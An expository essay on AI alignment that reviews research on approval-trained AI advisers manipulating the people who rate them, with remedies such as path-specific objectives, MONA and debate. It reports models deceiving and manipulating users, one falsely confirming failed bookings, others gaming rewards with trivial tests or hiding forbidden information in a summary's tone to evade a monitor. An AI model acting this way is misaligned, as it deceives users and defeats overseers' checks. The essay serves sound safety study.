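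A model may still be able to manipulate its goal even when it can't change the odds of each possible goal. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program that is assigned white or black by a coin toss and rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that it will be rewarded if the other side wins. Each goal still has a probability of one half after the swap, so the process is unriggable. The program makes the swap anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

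In simulations on a small grid, agents with riggable goals behaved oddly, in ways that suggest what a bad adviser might do. Banking was worth 10 points, medicine was worth 1, and each step took away 0.1. One agent knew its mother would say banker but still went to ask her, because only her answer made banking its goal. It scored 9.5 points, when going straight to banking would have scored 9.9. Another agent knew that both parents would say doctor, so it never asked. Until a parent answered, banking still counted for half of its goal, so it scored 4.9 points by that goal but −0.1 by the correct one. An adviser that expects the retiree to want the difficult thing has the same reason to avoid the subject.

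Approval by resulting standards is riggable almost by definition. Approval by present standards and approval after reflection without the model can both be uninfluenceable, because the first depends on what the retiree was like before the adviser arrived and the second on what would have happened without it. However, Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. If the retiree can correct the adviser's idea of what he wants at any time, which seems good, then the adviser has a reason to influence his corrections.

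### Preferences that an AI can change

Armstrong and colleagues treat the person mainly as a source of answers. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, explicitly model how the person's mind changes. At each step the person is in some cognitive state, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each state has its own way of scoring the AI's actions. Those actions can move the person to a different state.

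In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob would score this at −100 beforehand, but once converted he would score each further showing at +100. If the AI adds up his scores as he gives them, its total is −100 after the first step, zero after the second, and positive from the third. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to collect clicks over time have roughly this objective. If Bob as he ends up scores every step, including his own conversion, converting him is worthwhile even over a single step.

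Judging by the final state corresponds to approval by resulting standards. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of doing RLHF resembles this, since people compare answers after reading them. A model has little time to change a paid rater who reads one answer and moves on, but a user who gives a thumbs-up after a month of conversations may be applying standards that those conversations changed. Hindsight feedback could have the same weakness, since a real user looking back on a year's advice may judge it by standards the adviser helped to form.

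Judging by a person's present standards also causes problems. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, an AI that holds on to those preferences will keep him one, and will even convert him back if he starts to have doubts. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They also adapt the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man named Derek who badly wants to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that goes by his initial ambition encourages him to become a poet and keeps him at it, however miserable he gets. The AI therefore changes Derek's preferences a great deal while serving the ones he started with.

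They also consider scoring each step by the preferences the person would have had by then without the AI, which is close to approval after reflection without the AI. This avoids lock-in because people keep changing on their own. But it gives up on the AI helping them change for the better, and it wouldn't help Derek, who would have the same ambition even if the AI left him alone.

"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight objectives and finds that each either risks harmful influence or is so cautious that the AI would often do nothing. It offers some reassurance by noting that people help each other acceptably without a theory of which version of a person to serve.

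How far ahead an AI plans also affects whether it will influence the person. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases where the change is permanent, an AI that adds up real-time scores will always influence the person if the long-run average score is higher afterwards and it plans far enough ahead. Suppose the retiree's daily approval is 0.2 lower for the 30 days the adviser spends building trust, because he wanted an answer and isn't getting one. After that he rates the adviser at 0.95 a day, instead of the 0.8 he would have given an honest one. The adviser has lost 6 points and now gains 0.15 a day, so it breaks even 40 days later. An adviser that plans one week ahead would never start. But planning less far ahead isn't always safer. Clickbait gets the next click but loses a website its readers' trust, so a website that plans further ahead has more reason to write honest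 headlines.

### Training on feedback from susceptible users

An experiment with simulated users shows how quickly a model can learn to act on such incentives during training. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, talk with users played by another language model. They trained the chatbot on the users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, then repeated the process with new conversations. The users asked for help with personal problems, bookings, advice on whether to try something harmful, and opinions about politics.

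The chatbot had been through safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all of these settings. Within a few rounds it was encouraging users' harmful habits, claiming that failed bookings had gone through, and agreeing with extreme political views. The researchers then made nearly all users in the personal-problems setting immune to this influence. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the chatbot learned to identify them from details in their background and mislead them, while treating the rest properly. This fits the earlier calculation that an exception takes few bits to learn if some cue marks the cases it applies to. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language didn't detect the change.

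Williams and colleagues also had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before it answered. The chatbot nearly always justified its harmful replies by appealing to the user's wellbeing. A developer who read only the reasoning might have thought this model had learned considered approval or goodness as its target.

Most of this behavior wins quick approval without changing the user's standards. The closest match to the fourth reply is the setting where users were unsure whether to do something harmful. A user who went ahead had a good experience, which could raise the ratings of the chatbot's later messages. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which improved its ratings by leading more users to go ahead and have that experience. But Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic. They wrote the rules the simulated users followed when giving ratings, and in these settings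 the rules often gave harmful replies the highest ratings. The conversations were only one or two turns long. When they tried conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and didn't produce noticeably more harm.

One argument is that paid raters are harder to exploit than users, because the model usually has no information about the particular rater who will judge it. A personal AI adviser that stores every conversation has a great deal of information about its user.

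### How far conversation moves people

The fourth reply also assumes that talk can change a person's standards a lot and for a long time. In the largest experiments so far, the immediate effects were big but mostly faded.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report on 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first study, UK participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. Compared with a neutral chat, ordinary people moved participants' ratings by 4.7 points and elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3. AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more than the elite debaters did. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies did reliably better than the AI. In another study, participants could donate some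 of a £1 bonus. A conversation with AI raised donations by about 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised them by about 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how many claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people whose partner had told them more falsehoods were hardly more likely to suspect falsehoods.

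When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An earlier set of studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after one month. These are effects of single conversations, and an adviser would have many with the same person. If each conversation added 13 points, 40% of any effect survived each month, and the effects added up, the total would level off at about 22 points with one conversation a month and about 64 with one a week. Nobody has shown that the effects do add up like this, and later conversations would presumably add less as the person ran out of arguments he hadn't heard.

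*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on moral judgments, which are closer to standards than political opinions are. Fifty-three people rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale and then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot. The chatbot argued for leniency if the person had rated an act above the midpoint, and for strictness if they had rated it below. Lenient arguments lowered ratings from about 7.5 to 7.0, and strict ones raised them from about 3.2 to 4.4. Neither effect had faded two weeks later.

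The size of these shifts is doubtful. People who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a more moderate one next time, even without a chatbot. This design also pushes high ratings down and low ratings up, so some of the shift may not be due to the chatbot. Teng and colleagues report that extra analyses rule this explanation out, but the control ratings started near the middle of the scale and so make a weak comparison. Participants found the persuasive chatbot and a neutral one equally likable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer from this that participants didn't notice the influence, but it is less direct evidence than asking them.

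A model may not need to change people's opinions to change what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a conversation made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition, but the effects on behavior were uncorrelated with the effects on attitudes. An adviser could get the retiree to sign a form that he still wouldn't approve of on reflection. The adviser would score nothing for this under any of the three formulas, but it might score very well if its target were the signature.

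The most direct evidence on trust-building comes from a trial in which 2,028 UK adults talked with a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the chatbot's internal activations to make it act more or less eager for a relationship. People at first found the eager versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap was 4 points. They never found the eager versions more helpful, but they became more attached to them. They were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and scored nearly 3 points higher on a measure of reliance that included acting on the AI's advice.

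A month of friendliness from the chatbot made people slightly more reliant on it and somewhat less charmed by it. The trial showed nothing like a man endorsing whatever his adviser says. But Kirk and colleagues used one fixed level of warmth per person, and nobody trained the chatbot to win approval. A system that adapted to each user and learned from the results could win more approval, or do users more harm.

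### Teaching or manipulation

A rule against all influence would forbid the doctor's explanation, which raised the retiree's approval of the annuity, and we want an adviser to be able to give explanations like that. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop abstract, states that AI systems should not change people's values illegitimately or get in the way of legitimate change.

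A common way to distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation is by method. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes rational persuasion as having transparent goals and succeeding only if the evidence survives the person's scrutiny, while manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes rational persuasion as honest argument that leads people to "authentically endorse" their new beliefs. The retiree wholeheartedly endorses the trust-building once it is over, so endorsement alone can't separate persuasion from manipulation, and the distinction depends on what makes an endorsement authentic.

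One way to make this more precise is to ask whether the method convinces people more often when the conclusion is true. Suppose an honest explanation convinces the retiree to buy an annuity 80% of the time if it is good for him and 20% of the time if it isn't. If he is convinced, the odds that the annuity is good for him are multiplied by $0.8/0.2$, or 4. The trust-building convinces him 95% of the time in either case, so the odds are multiplied by $0.95/0.95$, or 1. He is more likely to approve, but his approval is no longer evidence that the annuity is good for him. By this measure, the persuasive conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied look worse than ordinary teaching, even though they consisted largely of facts and arguments, because false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

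This test suits questions of fact. It helps less when the retiree is deciding how much his own comfort matters compared with his children's inheritance, because there may be no correct answer for the method to track. Then it seems more useful to ask whether he knows that his view is being changed and what the adviser wants, and whether he can stop the process or hear from somebody who disagrees. The doctor's explanation would work just as well if she first said she hoped to change his mind, but the trust-building would probably fail if he were told that its purpose was to make him agree with everything. Sharma and colleagues go further and see a risk whenever an AI substitutes its own value judgments for the user's, however good its intentions.

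*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) treats philosophy as the model for changing someone's mind while leaving the judgment to him. That fits the doctor, who gives him reasons he can examine without her. A good teacher should also leave him better able to think about the next question, and the evidence that AI does this is mixed. In a month-long study of people who discussed possible misinformation with an AI, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), agreement with the AI rose from 23.0% to 28.5%. The share of independent thinking in what people said stayed at about 7%, so they seem to have learned to agree with the AI more than to judge for themselves. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a conversation with an AI made people more willing to admit that they might be wrong. The effect was moderate (0.41 standard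 deviations) and hadn't shrunk after two weeks. This looks like a benign way to influence reflection, though a humbler person could also be easier to talk into things.

Carroll and colleagues offer a test that avoids defining legitimacy. They count a policy as unambiguously desirable if the person would rate it at least as highly as the AI doing nothing, in every state of mind the AI could bring about. The trust-building fails this test because the retiree objects to it beforehand. But a useful policy can also fail because the person would have eccentric views in just one of those states, and in the example of Bob, only doing nothing passes.

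They also point out that the mathematics doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. Suppose the numbers are the same as Bob's, but the AI gets a man who hates exercise to go running, and he comes to love it. He scores the first run at −100 and later runs at +100. Many people would want the AI to go ahead in this case, but a formula that uses only the scores treats it the same as Bob's.

### Corruption that nobody intends

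The fourth reply comes from an adviser that is trying to change its client. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI alignment, worries that even an AI that sincerely tries to help could corrupt people's values. Image classifiers work well on ordinary pictures but fail on pictures designed to fool them, and Dai sees no reason to think that human values are sturdier. People's values may make sense only in situations somewhat like the ones they are used to. An AI that searches for what people like most would in effect be searching for the inputs on which their judgment fails. It could put them in new situations faster than their moral thinking can adapt, offer them pleasures they can't resist, or answer a sincere request for moral arguments with ones that are extremely persuasive but wrong.

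The retiree's misleading chart, which came out of steps he had approved, was a small case of this.

Dai also worries about AIs that work for somebody else. Training a system to change people's minds is easy, because its developers can check whether the minds changed, but training one to protect people from manipulation is much harder, because it has to tell manipulation from useful information. People who are certain of their values can tell their AI to block every message that might change those values, but people who think they still have something to learn would also be blocking messages they could learn from.

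One reply is that people can reason explicitly and notice when their quick reactions have become unreliable. They have used this ability to cope with a world very unlike the one they evolved in. Dai agrees that reasoning and intuition can check each other, but thinks both may fail in the same direction, as they seem to in cults. Dai also thinks a powerful AI would put them under far more pressure than any cult leader could.

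Another reply is that an AI with our values would also dislike having those values corrupted, and would be clever enough to see the danger. Dai answers that the AI would take the danger only as seriously as its user does. Even with a careful user, it would often need to ask what he wants, and any phrasing of the question might influence the answer, so an AI that avoided every such risk could hardly do anything.

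Designers could instead have the AI go by what people would approve of after reflecting in a safe environment, away from its influence. This seems the best of these answers, though Dai doubts that even idealized people are perfectly safe. *How to prevent "aligned" AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values?*, a reply to this worry, also points out that as people and AI grow together, it will become harder to work out what people would have valued if AI had never existed. In the first week, the adviser could make a fair guess at what the retiree would think without it. After ten years of daily conversation, he could hardly say himself, and his wife and friends, who might have helped him answer, will have had advisers of their own.

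## Ways to keep the model from steering the reflection

The retiree may need the model's help to judge the model's advice. An annuity contract can run to eighty pages, and he may judge it badly without a summary. But if the model writes the summary, it also determines which clauses he will think about, and so may steer his judgment. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano would have AI assistants help the rater, but he warns that if a system optimizes for ratings, the actions it shows people may distort their judgment as soon as they look at them. He notes that some safety researchers consider this risk a deal-breaker.

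A model can still steer a person's reflection if it asks questions instead of explaining things. As Armstrong pointed out in *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), an agent that learns its values by asking people can often predict their answers. It may then skip a question, or word it to get a different answer, which makes its learning riggable.

An independent doctor or lawyer could help the rater in the model's place, but only on subjects that some person understands about as well as the model does. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to let a model inform the rater without giving it a reason to steer him.

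### Judging plans by present standards

An agent that seeks a high score from a scoring program can easily cheat by rewriting the program. Suppose the program gives 5 points for fetching coffee, and the agent could change it to give 1,000 points for doing nothing. If the agent picks the plan that it predicts will end with the highest score, it rewrites the program. If it scores both plans with the current program, it fetches the coffee, because rewriting the program produces no coffee and so earns no points.

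In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski (2018) calls the first agent's temptation to take control of its own reward the easy problem of wireheading. The hard problem arises when the score depends on what a person likes, because the agent can then raise its score by changing what the person likes. Demski sees Christiano's approval-directed agents as the same trick applied again. They put the person's judgment inside the process that chooses each action, so the person as he is now evaluates any plan to change him. The weeks of trust-building score 0.1 by the retiree's present standards, instead of 0.95, so the model gives him the balanced comparison.

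Developers could instead give low ratings to every kind of manipulation they can think of. Demski explains why this eventually fails with agents that tamper with their reward. The designers have to list the tricks in advance, and as the agent gets smarter it can find tricks that aren't on the list. Judging by present standards needs no list, because the retiree would object to most tricks once he understood them, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

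The drawback is that the model ignores what he would learn later, which is the lock-in that Carroll and colleagues describe. This problem can be smaller if his present standards include a wish to hear good arguments. He would then approve beforehand of a conversation that might change his mind, though the model would still judge that conversation by what he thinks of it now.

### Approval from an imagined person

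Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might work if it resembled the brain, thinks people already use this approach. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (Byrnes 2026), he rejects the training methods that Christiano proposed for approval-directed agents (the "IDA" of the title) but tries to save the idea behind them. His example is Alex, who takes pride in being honest, partly because he admires a man named Hugh who prizes honesty. Alex would love Hugh's approval, and he could get it by deceiving Hugh into thinking him honest. But Alex imagines Hugh hearing about the plan now, before it has fooled him, and being appalled, so Alex dislikes the plan too.

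Alex's pride shows that an intelligent agent can care a great deal about someone's approval without wanting to win it by deceit. Byrnes concedes that Alex may still cheat if other considerations outweigh the pride. Hugh's actual opinion may also differ from the one Alex imagines.

Byrnes takes two unsolved problems from Demski's post. One is that a real person can't evaluate plans as the model considers them, because the plans exist in the model's own internal terms and there might be billions or trillions of them. The model therefore needs a learned stand-in for the person, and the stand-in will sometimes be wrong.

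As in Carey's objection to the crater, even modest errors matter if the model searches widely. Suppose every manipulative plan deserves a score of 0.1, and the stand-in's scores for these plans have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.15. If the model considers 1,000 such plans, the highest score will be about 0.59, and the model will still choose the balanced comparison, which scores 0.8. If it considers a million, the highest score will be about 0.83, and the model will choose a manipulation that the retiree would have rejected.

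The other problem is that the stand-in may not be competent to judge the AI's ideas. An AI inventing new technology might consider exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase Byrnes made up, and a stand-in that imitates a present-day person would have no idea whether that was wise. One commenter suggested rewarding the AI for explanations that the stand-in can follow, since the AI must have built the new concept out of simpler ones. This might work, but it brings back the original dilemma, because the AI would again be choosing what to tell its judge.

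Wei Dai asked how imagined approval could stay tied to anything outside the imagination. Dai saw no feedback that would correct the imagined person's approval if it drifted away from what is actually good. Dai also couldn't think of anyone in philosophy or long-term strategy whose main motive was the approval of fictional or historical figures, and thought people in those fields mostly wanted the approval of living colleagues. Byrnes replied that he was trying to learn what brains can do and had no plan for building safe AI. He added that pride of this kind grows out of a lifetime of other people's approval but isn't the same as planning to get more.

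The doubt seems justified. If the adviser imagines a retiree who hates annuities more than the real one does, only the real retiree can correct that mistake. The adviser must then not interfere with his corrections, and it will refrain only if the imagined retiree already objects to such interference.

### Raters from other possible futures

The 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge ends with a rough proposal for a safer kind of reflection. The proposal assumes that researchers have solved the report's main problem, so that an AI honestly answers simple questions about what it predicts.

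A person today can't judge a distant future, so Christiano and colleagues would have him judge only the next day. He looks at the versions of himself that might exist tomorrow under each action the AI is considering, and chooses the one he would most trust to decide for him. If one has eaten and another has missed a meal, he will probably prefer the first. The chosen version then picks a successor in the same way, and so on through a long chain. The AI takes the action that it predicts the last person in the chain would like best. It can do this without predicting that person's opinions in detail, mostly by keeping people safe and keeping their options open until they have worked out what they want.

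An AI that followed this rule carelessly could still make future people easy to please. The proposal therefore separates the person who evaluates a possible world from the people who live in it. The adviser would gain nothing by befriending the retiree until he endorses everything, because a version of the retiree from a different future would do the scoring. The evaluator still relies on AI to protect him and to tell him what would happen in the world he is judging.

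Some manipulation would be too subtle for its target to recognize. In the report's example, a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips shows a man a ten-second advertisement, and five years later the man decides to devote himself to making them. He can examine his reasoning and find nothing wrong. But beforehand he had no strong preference about which advertisement to watch, and nearly all the versions of him who watched a different one think the paperclips are a bad idea. Averaging the ratings of all these versions leaves the marketer with almost no effect on the result. If 99 of them rate the paperclip plan at 0.1 and one rates it at 0.95, the average is about 0.11.

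This method relies on successful manipulation being rare among the futures that looked equally good at the start, so nobody has to understand how the advertisement works or even notice that it was manipulative. Christiano and colleagues describe a case where the method would fail. If most mixtures of gases would slowly drive people mad, and the AI averaged over many possible atmospheres, it would treat madness as the normal result of reflection and sanity as the exception. They would therefore add a presumption in favor of conditions like those people are used to. Favoring whatever would happen by default wouldn't work, because the default may include other people's manipulation.

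The chain can also go wrong gradually. If each choice of a successor had a 1% chance of ruining everything that followed, only about 37% of chains would survive 100 steps. The report's answer is that people already face this risk without AI, since each day's choices affect who they will be the next day.

An outside evaluator also has less information than the people he is judging for. He knows only what he thought to ask about living on an annuity, and lacks the experience of a man who has done it for twenty years. The AI may not be able to answer his questions, since many of them concern what people would have said in situations that never happened. Christiano and colleagues call the treatment of subtle manipulation their best current guess and expect that making it precise will take much more work.

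### Holding the rater's mind at its default

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives a more exact way to remove the benefit an agent gets from changing somebody. It calls part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify how that part should be and easy to harm it on purpose. A person's political beliefs are one example. The agent may affect the delicate part, but it gets no credit for results it achieves by doing so.

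Let $a$ be an action, $\bar a$ a default action such as saying nothing, and $\pi$ the way the agent will act afterwards. Let $Z_{\bar a}$ be how the delicate part would develop after the default action. The agent then chooses $a$ to maximize the expected value of

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\, Z_{\bar a},\, a} ,$$

which is the total reward it would collect if it took action $a$ while the delicate part developed as though it had taken $\bar a$.

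In the retiree's case, the delicate part is his standards. The formula scores a plan $x$ at $A_{\theta_d}(x)$, where $\theta_d$ stands for the standards he would have after a default plan $d$. Freezing his standards at today's gives approval by present standards. Predicting how they would develop if the adviser stayed silent gives approval after reflection without the model. The trust-building scores 0.1 under both methods.

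In a simple test world, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns only 1 point because the ice cream melts before the agent arrives. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push him into the river. An ordinary agent pushes him in. If the researchers treat the person's position as delicate, the agent plans as if that position stays at its starting value, so it expects the short path to remain blocked and takes the long one. The agent doesn't try to change the delicate part, but it still responds to changes there, so if the person ends up in the river by accident, it takes the short path.

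The second experiment simulated an article recommendation service whose readers become more interested in the topics it shows them. Farquhar and colleagues treated the readers' preferences as delicate but allowed the system to influence their loyalty to the service. Their method lost little accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time. It slowed the drift in preferences but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations changed preferences somewhat, and accurate ones changed them more because they showed readers the same topics repeatedly.

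The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do much damage. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a system to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but withstands a lot of fumbling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already hear from many sides. But someone who talks to one adviser every day hears from fewer sides, and if the most useful adviser is also the one they come to depend on, their standards may shift even though the adviser gains nothing from it.

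Holding his mind at its default also removes the adviser's credit for teaching him. The doctor's explanation raised his approval of the annuity from 0.7 to 0.9. If his beliefs about his health count as delicate, an adviser gets no credit for that increase and has less reason to explain anything. If developers protect only his values, the adviser gets credit for a true explanation, but also for a false one that he believes. His trust in the adviser is hard to classify as either a value or a belief. The researchers say that deciding what to treat as delicate is a complicated ethical choice.

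Developers would also have to estimate how the retiree would respond to the advice if his mind had developed as though he hadn't heard it, which they can never observe. Experiments alone can't identify such responses, except for effects within a single time step. A simulation can supply them, but only if it predicts how people change.

### Approval before the outcome

A different approach changes how far ahead training rewards a model for planning. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine short-sighted training with far-sighted ratings. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$ according to its own reward plus the rewards that follow it:

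$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j>i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right],$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. MONA replaces the sum over later rewards with a forecast:

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i) .$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what happens next. The model can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer at the time.

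In the earlier example, the adviser gave up 0.2 points of approval a day for 30 days while building trust, then gained 0.15 a day from the retiree's new devotion. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits those gains to the earlier messages that made them possible. Under MONA, each message still has its loss of 0.2 and gets no credit for the devotion, unless the overseer predicts that the message will do the retiree good.

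The researchers tested the method in three settings. In one, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, reviewed invented loan applications in two steps. It first wrote a summary without the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalized any mention of it. It then accepted or rejected the application on the basis of the summary alone. The data were rigged so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With 1 point for each correct decision and −1 for each wrong one, the best average score without using nationality was

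$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4 .$$

After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored well above 0.4 and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary. When two applications differed only in nationality, it described the Welsh woman's finances favorably and the English woman's with suspicion. With MONA, the model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference to its decisions. Both methods used the same rewards, including the same monitor.

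In another setting, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It got one reward for correct tests, even if they didn't cover the problem, and another for a program that passed them. Ordinary training taught the model to write the same trivial test ten times. When asked for a program to sort a list, for instance, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. This model got a higher measured reward than one trained with MONA, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests.

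These experiments resemble the retiree's problem in that an early action shapes the conditions under which somebody will judge a later one, and no single step looks bad enough to reveal the scheme. But the experiments had only two steps, and nobody's values changed.

The overseer's forecast must not depend on what actually happens. Farquhar and colleagues rated each loan summary by giving it to a separate, unchanging copy of the model and scoring the copy's decision. The hidden signals came back, as the model learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the copy. This requirement conflicts with the hindsight simulation of Liang and colleagues, which improved shopping advice by showing raters the consequences. Hindsight seems better for a single conversation about a television, because the main danger is a false promise that the outcome will expose, but ratings given in advance seem safer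 for an adviser who has months to influence the person looking back.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA removes the model's incentive to control later situations and rewards, but the model still has an incentive to control its approval for the current step. It can earn a high rating by misleading the overseer about what its action will achieve. They also say that MONA can't fix sycophancy in single replies, so the incentive to give an agreeable answer would be as strong as before.

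The length of a step therefore matters. If developers treat a month of messages as one step, training can reward the whole trust-building campaign. If each message is a step, raters may approve of each friendly "good morning" for its own sake, and the retiree may become devoted to the adviser even though training never rewarded that.

Overseers could get the forecast from a wiser source, such as a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. The model could then learn plans that an ordinary overseer wouldn't understand. But traders in the market might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary and correctly bet on a high score without mentioning that the model was cheating.

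The method also gives up good plans whose value nobody can foresee. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder at first but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think a system trained with MONA would rarely if ever play such a move, since no expert would have approved it in advance. In January 2025 they advised against using MONA to train the systems of that time, because the risks from those systems were still limited. They thought much more capable systems might need it, along with other safeguards.

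### Advisers who argue with each other

Developers can also leave the retiree open to influence but give the model an opponent. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge, and training rewards the winner. If one adviser mentions only the fund's good record, the other can win by bringing up the fees. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a debate could help a person choose whom to trust with later decisions. They also propose training an AI critic to point out how a rater might be wrong. If the rater then becomes unsure, developers can discard the rating, which loses some data but avoids training on confident mistakes.

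Debate helps if it is easier to expose a false claim than to discredit a true one. Suppose an unanswered claim convinces the retiree 60% of the time, whether it is true or false. An opponent talks him out of half of the false claims he would have believed, but only a tenth of the true ones. False claims now convince him 30% of the time and true ones 54%. When he is convinced, the odds that the claim is true rise by a factor of 0.54/0.30, or 1.8. Without the opponent, they would not change. If the opponent could discredit true claims as easily as false ones, the retiree would believe fewer claims but be no better informed.

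People would need the opponent's help to spot false claims, since false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones in the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied. But people there heard from one persuader at a time, so the study doesn't show how much an opponent would help.

An opponent may also be too effective. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently sophisticated AI might make a person doubt anything. Such an opponent could leave its developers with no ratings to learn from. The researchers hope to prevent this by ensuring that the assistants at each stage are trustworthy, which assumes that a weaker version of the problem has already been solved.

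Debaters also have no reason to raise a point that would hurt them both, such as that the retiree relies too much on AI advisers. And when he is weighing his own comfort against his children's inheritance, there may be no false claim for either debater to expose, so the verdict may depend on who spoke last.

The retiree could question two advisers separately instead of having them argue. If they can't communicate, each has to keep its story consistent with the other's without knowing what the other was asked. Christiano and colleagues mention a formal version of this from the theory of computation, in which a weak questioner can verify far more with two cooperating experts who can't communicate than with two who compete. The retiree could ask one copy of the adviser what the fund lost in its worst year and another how long it took to recover. This would catch invented facts better than shared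 bias, since two copies of one model probably flatter him in the same way.

### What developers can enforce in training

Some of these remedies describe a safe target without making a model aim at it. If a model has already learned to judge plans by the retiree's present standards, or by those of a version of him from another future, it has no reason to befriend him to win his agreement. If it has instead learned to judge a plan by the standards he would hold as a result of that plan, telling it about the other readings won't necessarily change its aim, and it may keep writing to him every morning even if it can describe those readings perfectly.

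Developers can turn both descriptions into ways of collecting ratings. To train on present standards, they can ask people to rate a plan before the model carries it out, which is close to what MONA does. To imitate an evaluator from another future, they can show a month of the adviser's messages to people who have never talked to it. Those people haven't become attached to the adviser, so they may find its interest in the daughter and the will odd. But they know less about the retiree than he does, and the model still wrote the messages they read.

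MONA works regardless of how a model behaves when training starts. Farquhar and colleagues showed this in their third setting, a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the round when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera with one box can push both boxes in and collect the reward twice. The researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera. MONA trained it to push in one box and stop, in about as many steps as an untrained agent needed to learn this.

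That agent had only a habit to unlearn, and training repeatedly put it in situations where the habit showed. A language model could pick up a longer-term aim from its pretraining or from the character its developers tried to give it, and Farquhar and colleagues warn that such a model might pursue schemes that the training never rewarded. If the training consists of short conversations, the model may never get the chance to spend weeks winning somebody's trust, so MONA would have no such behavior to correct. Path-specific objectives have a similar limit, because a simulation that leaves out how people become attached to an adviser can't remove the credit the model gets for causing that attachment.

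Debate can continue after training if the retiree has access to both advisers, but he may not want it to. After a month of pleasant mornings with one, he could decide the other is rude and switch it off.
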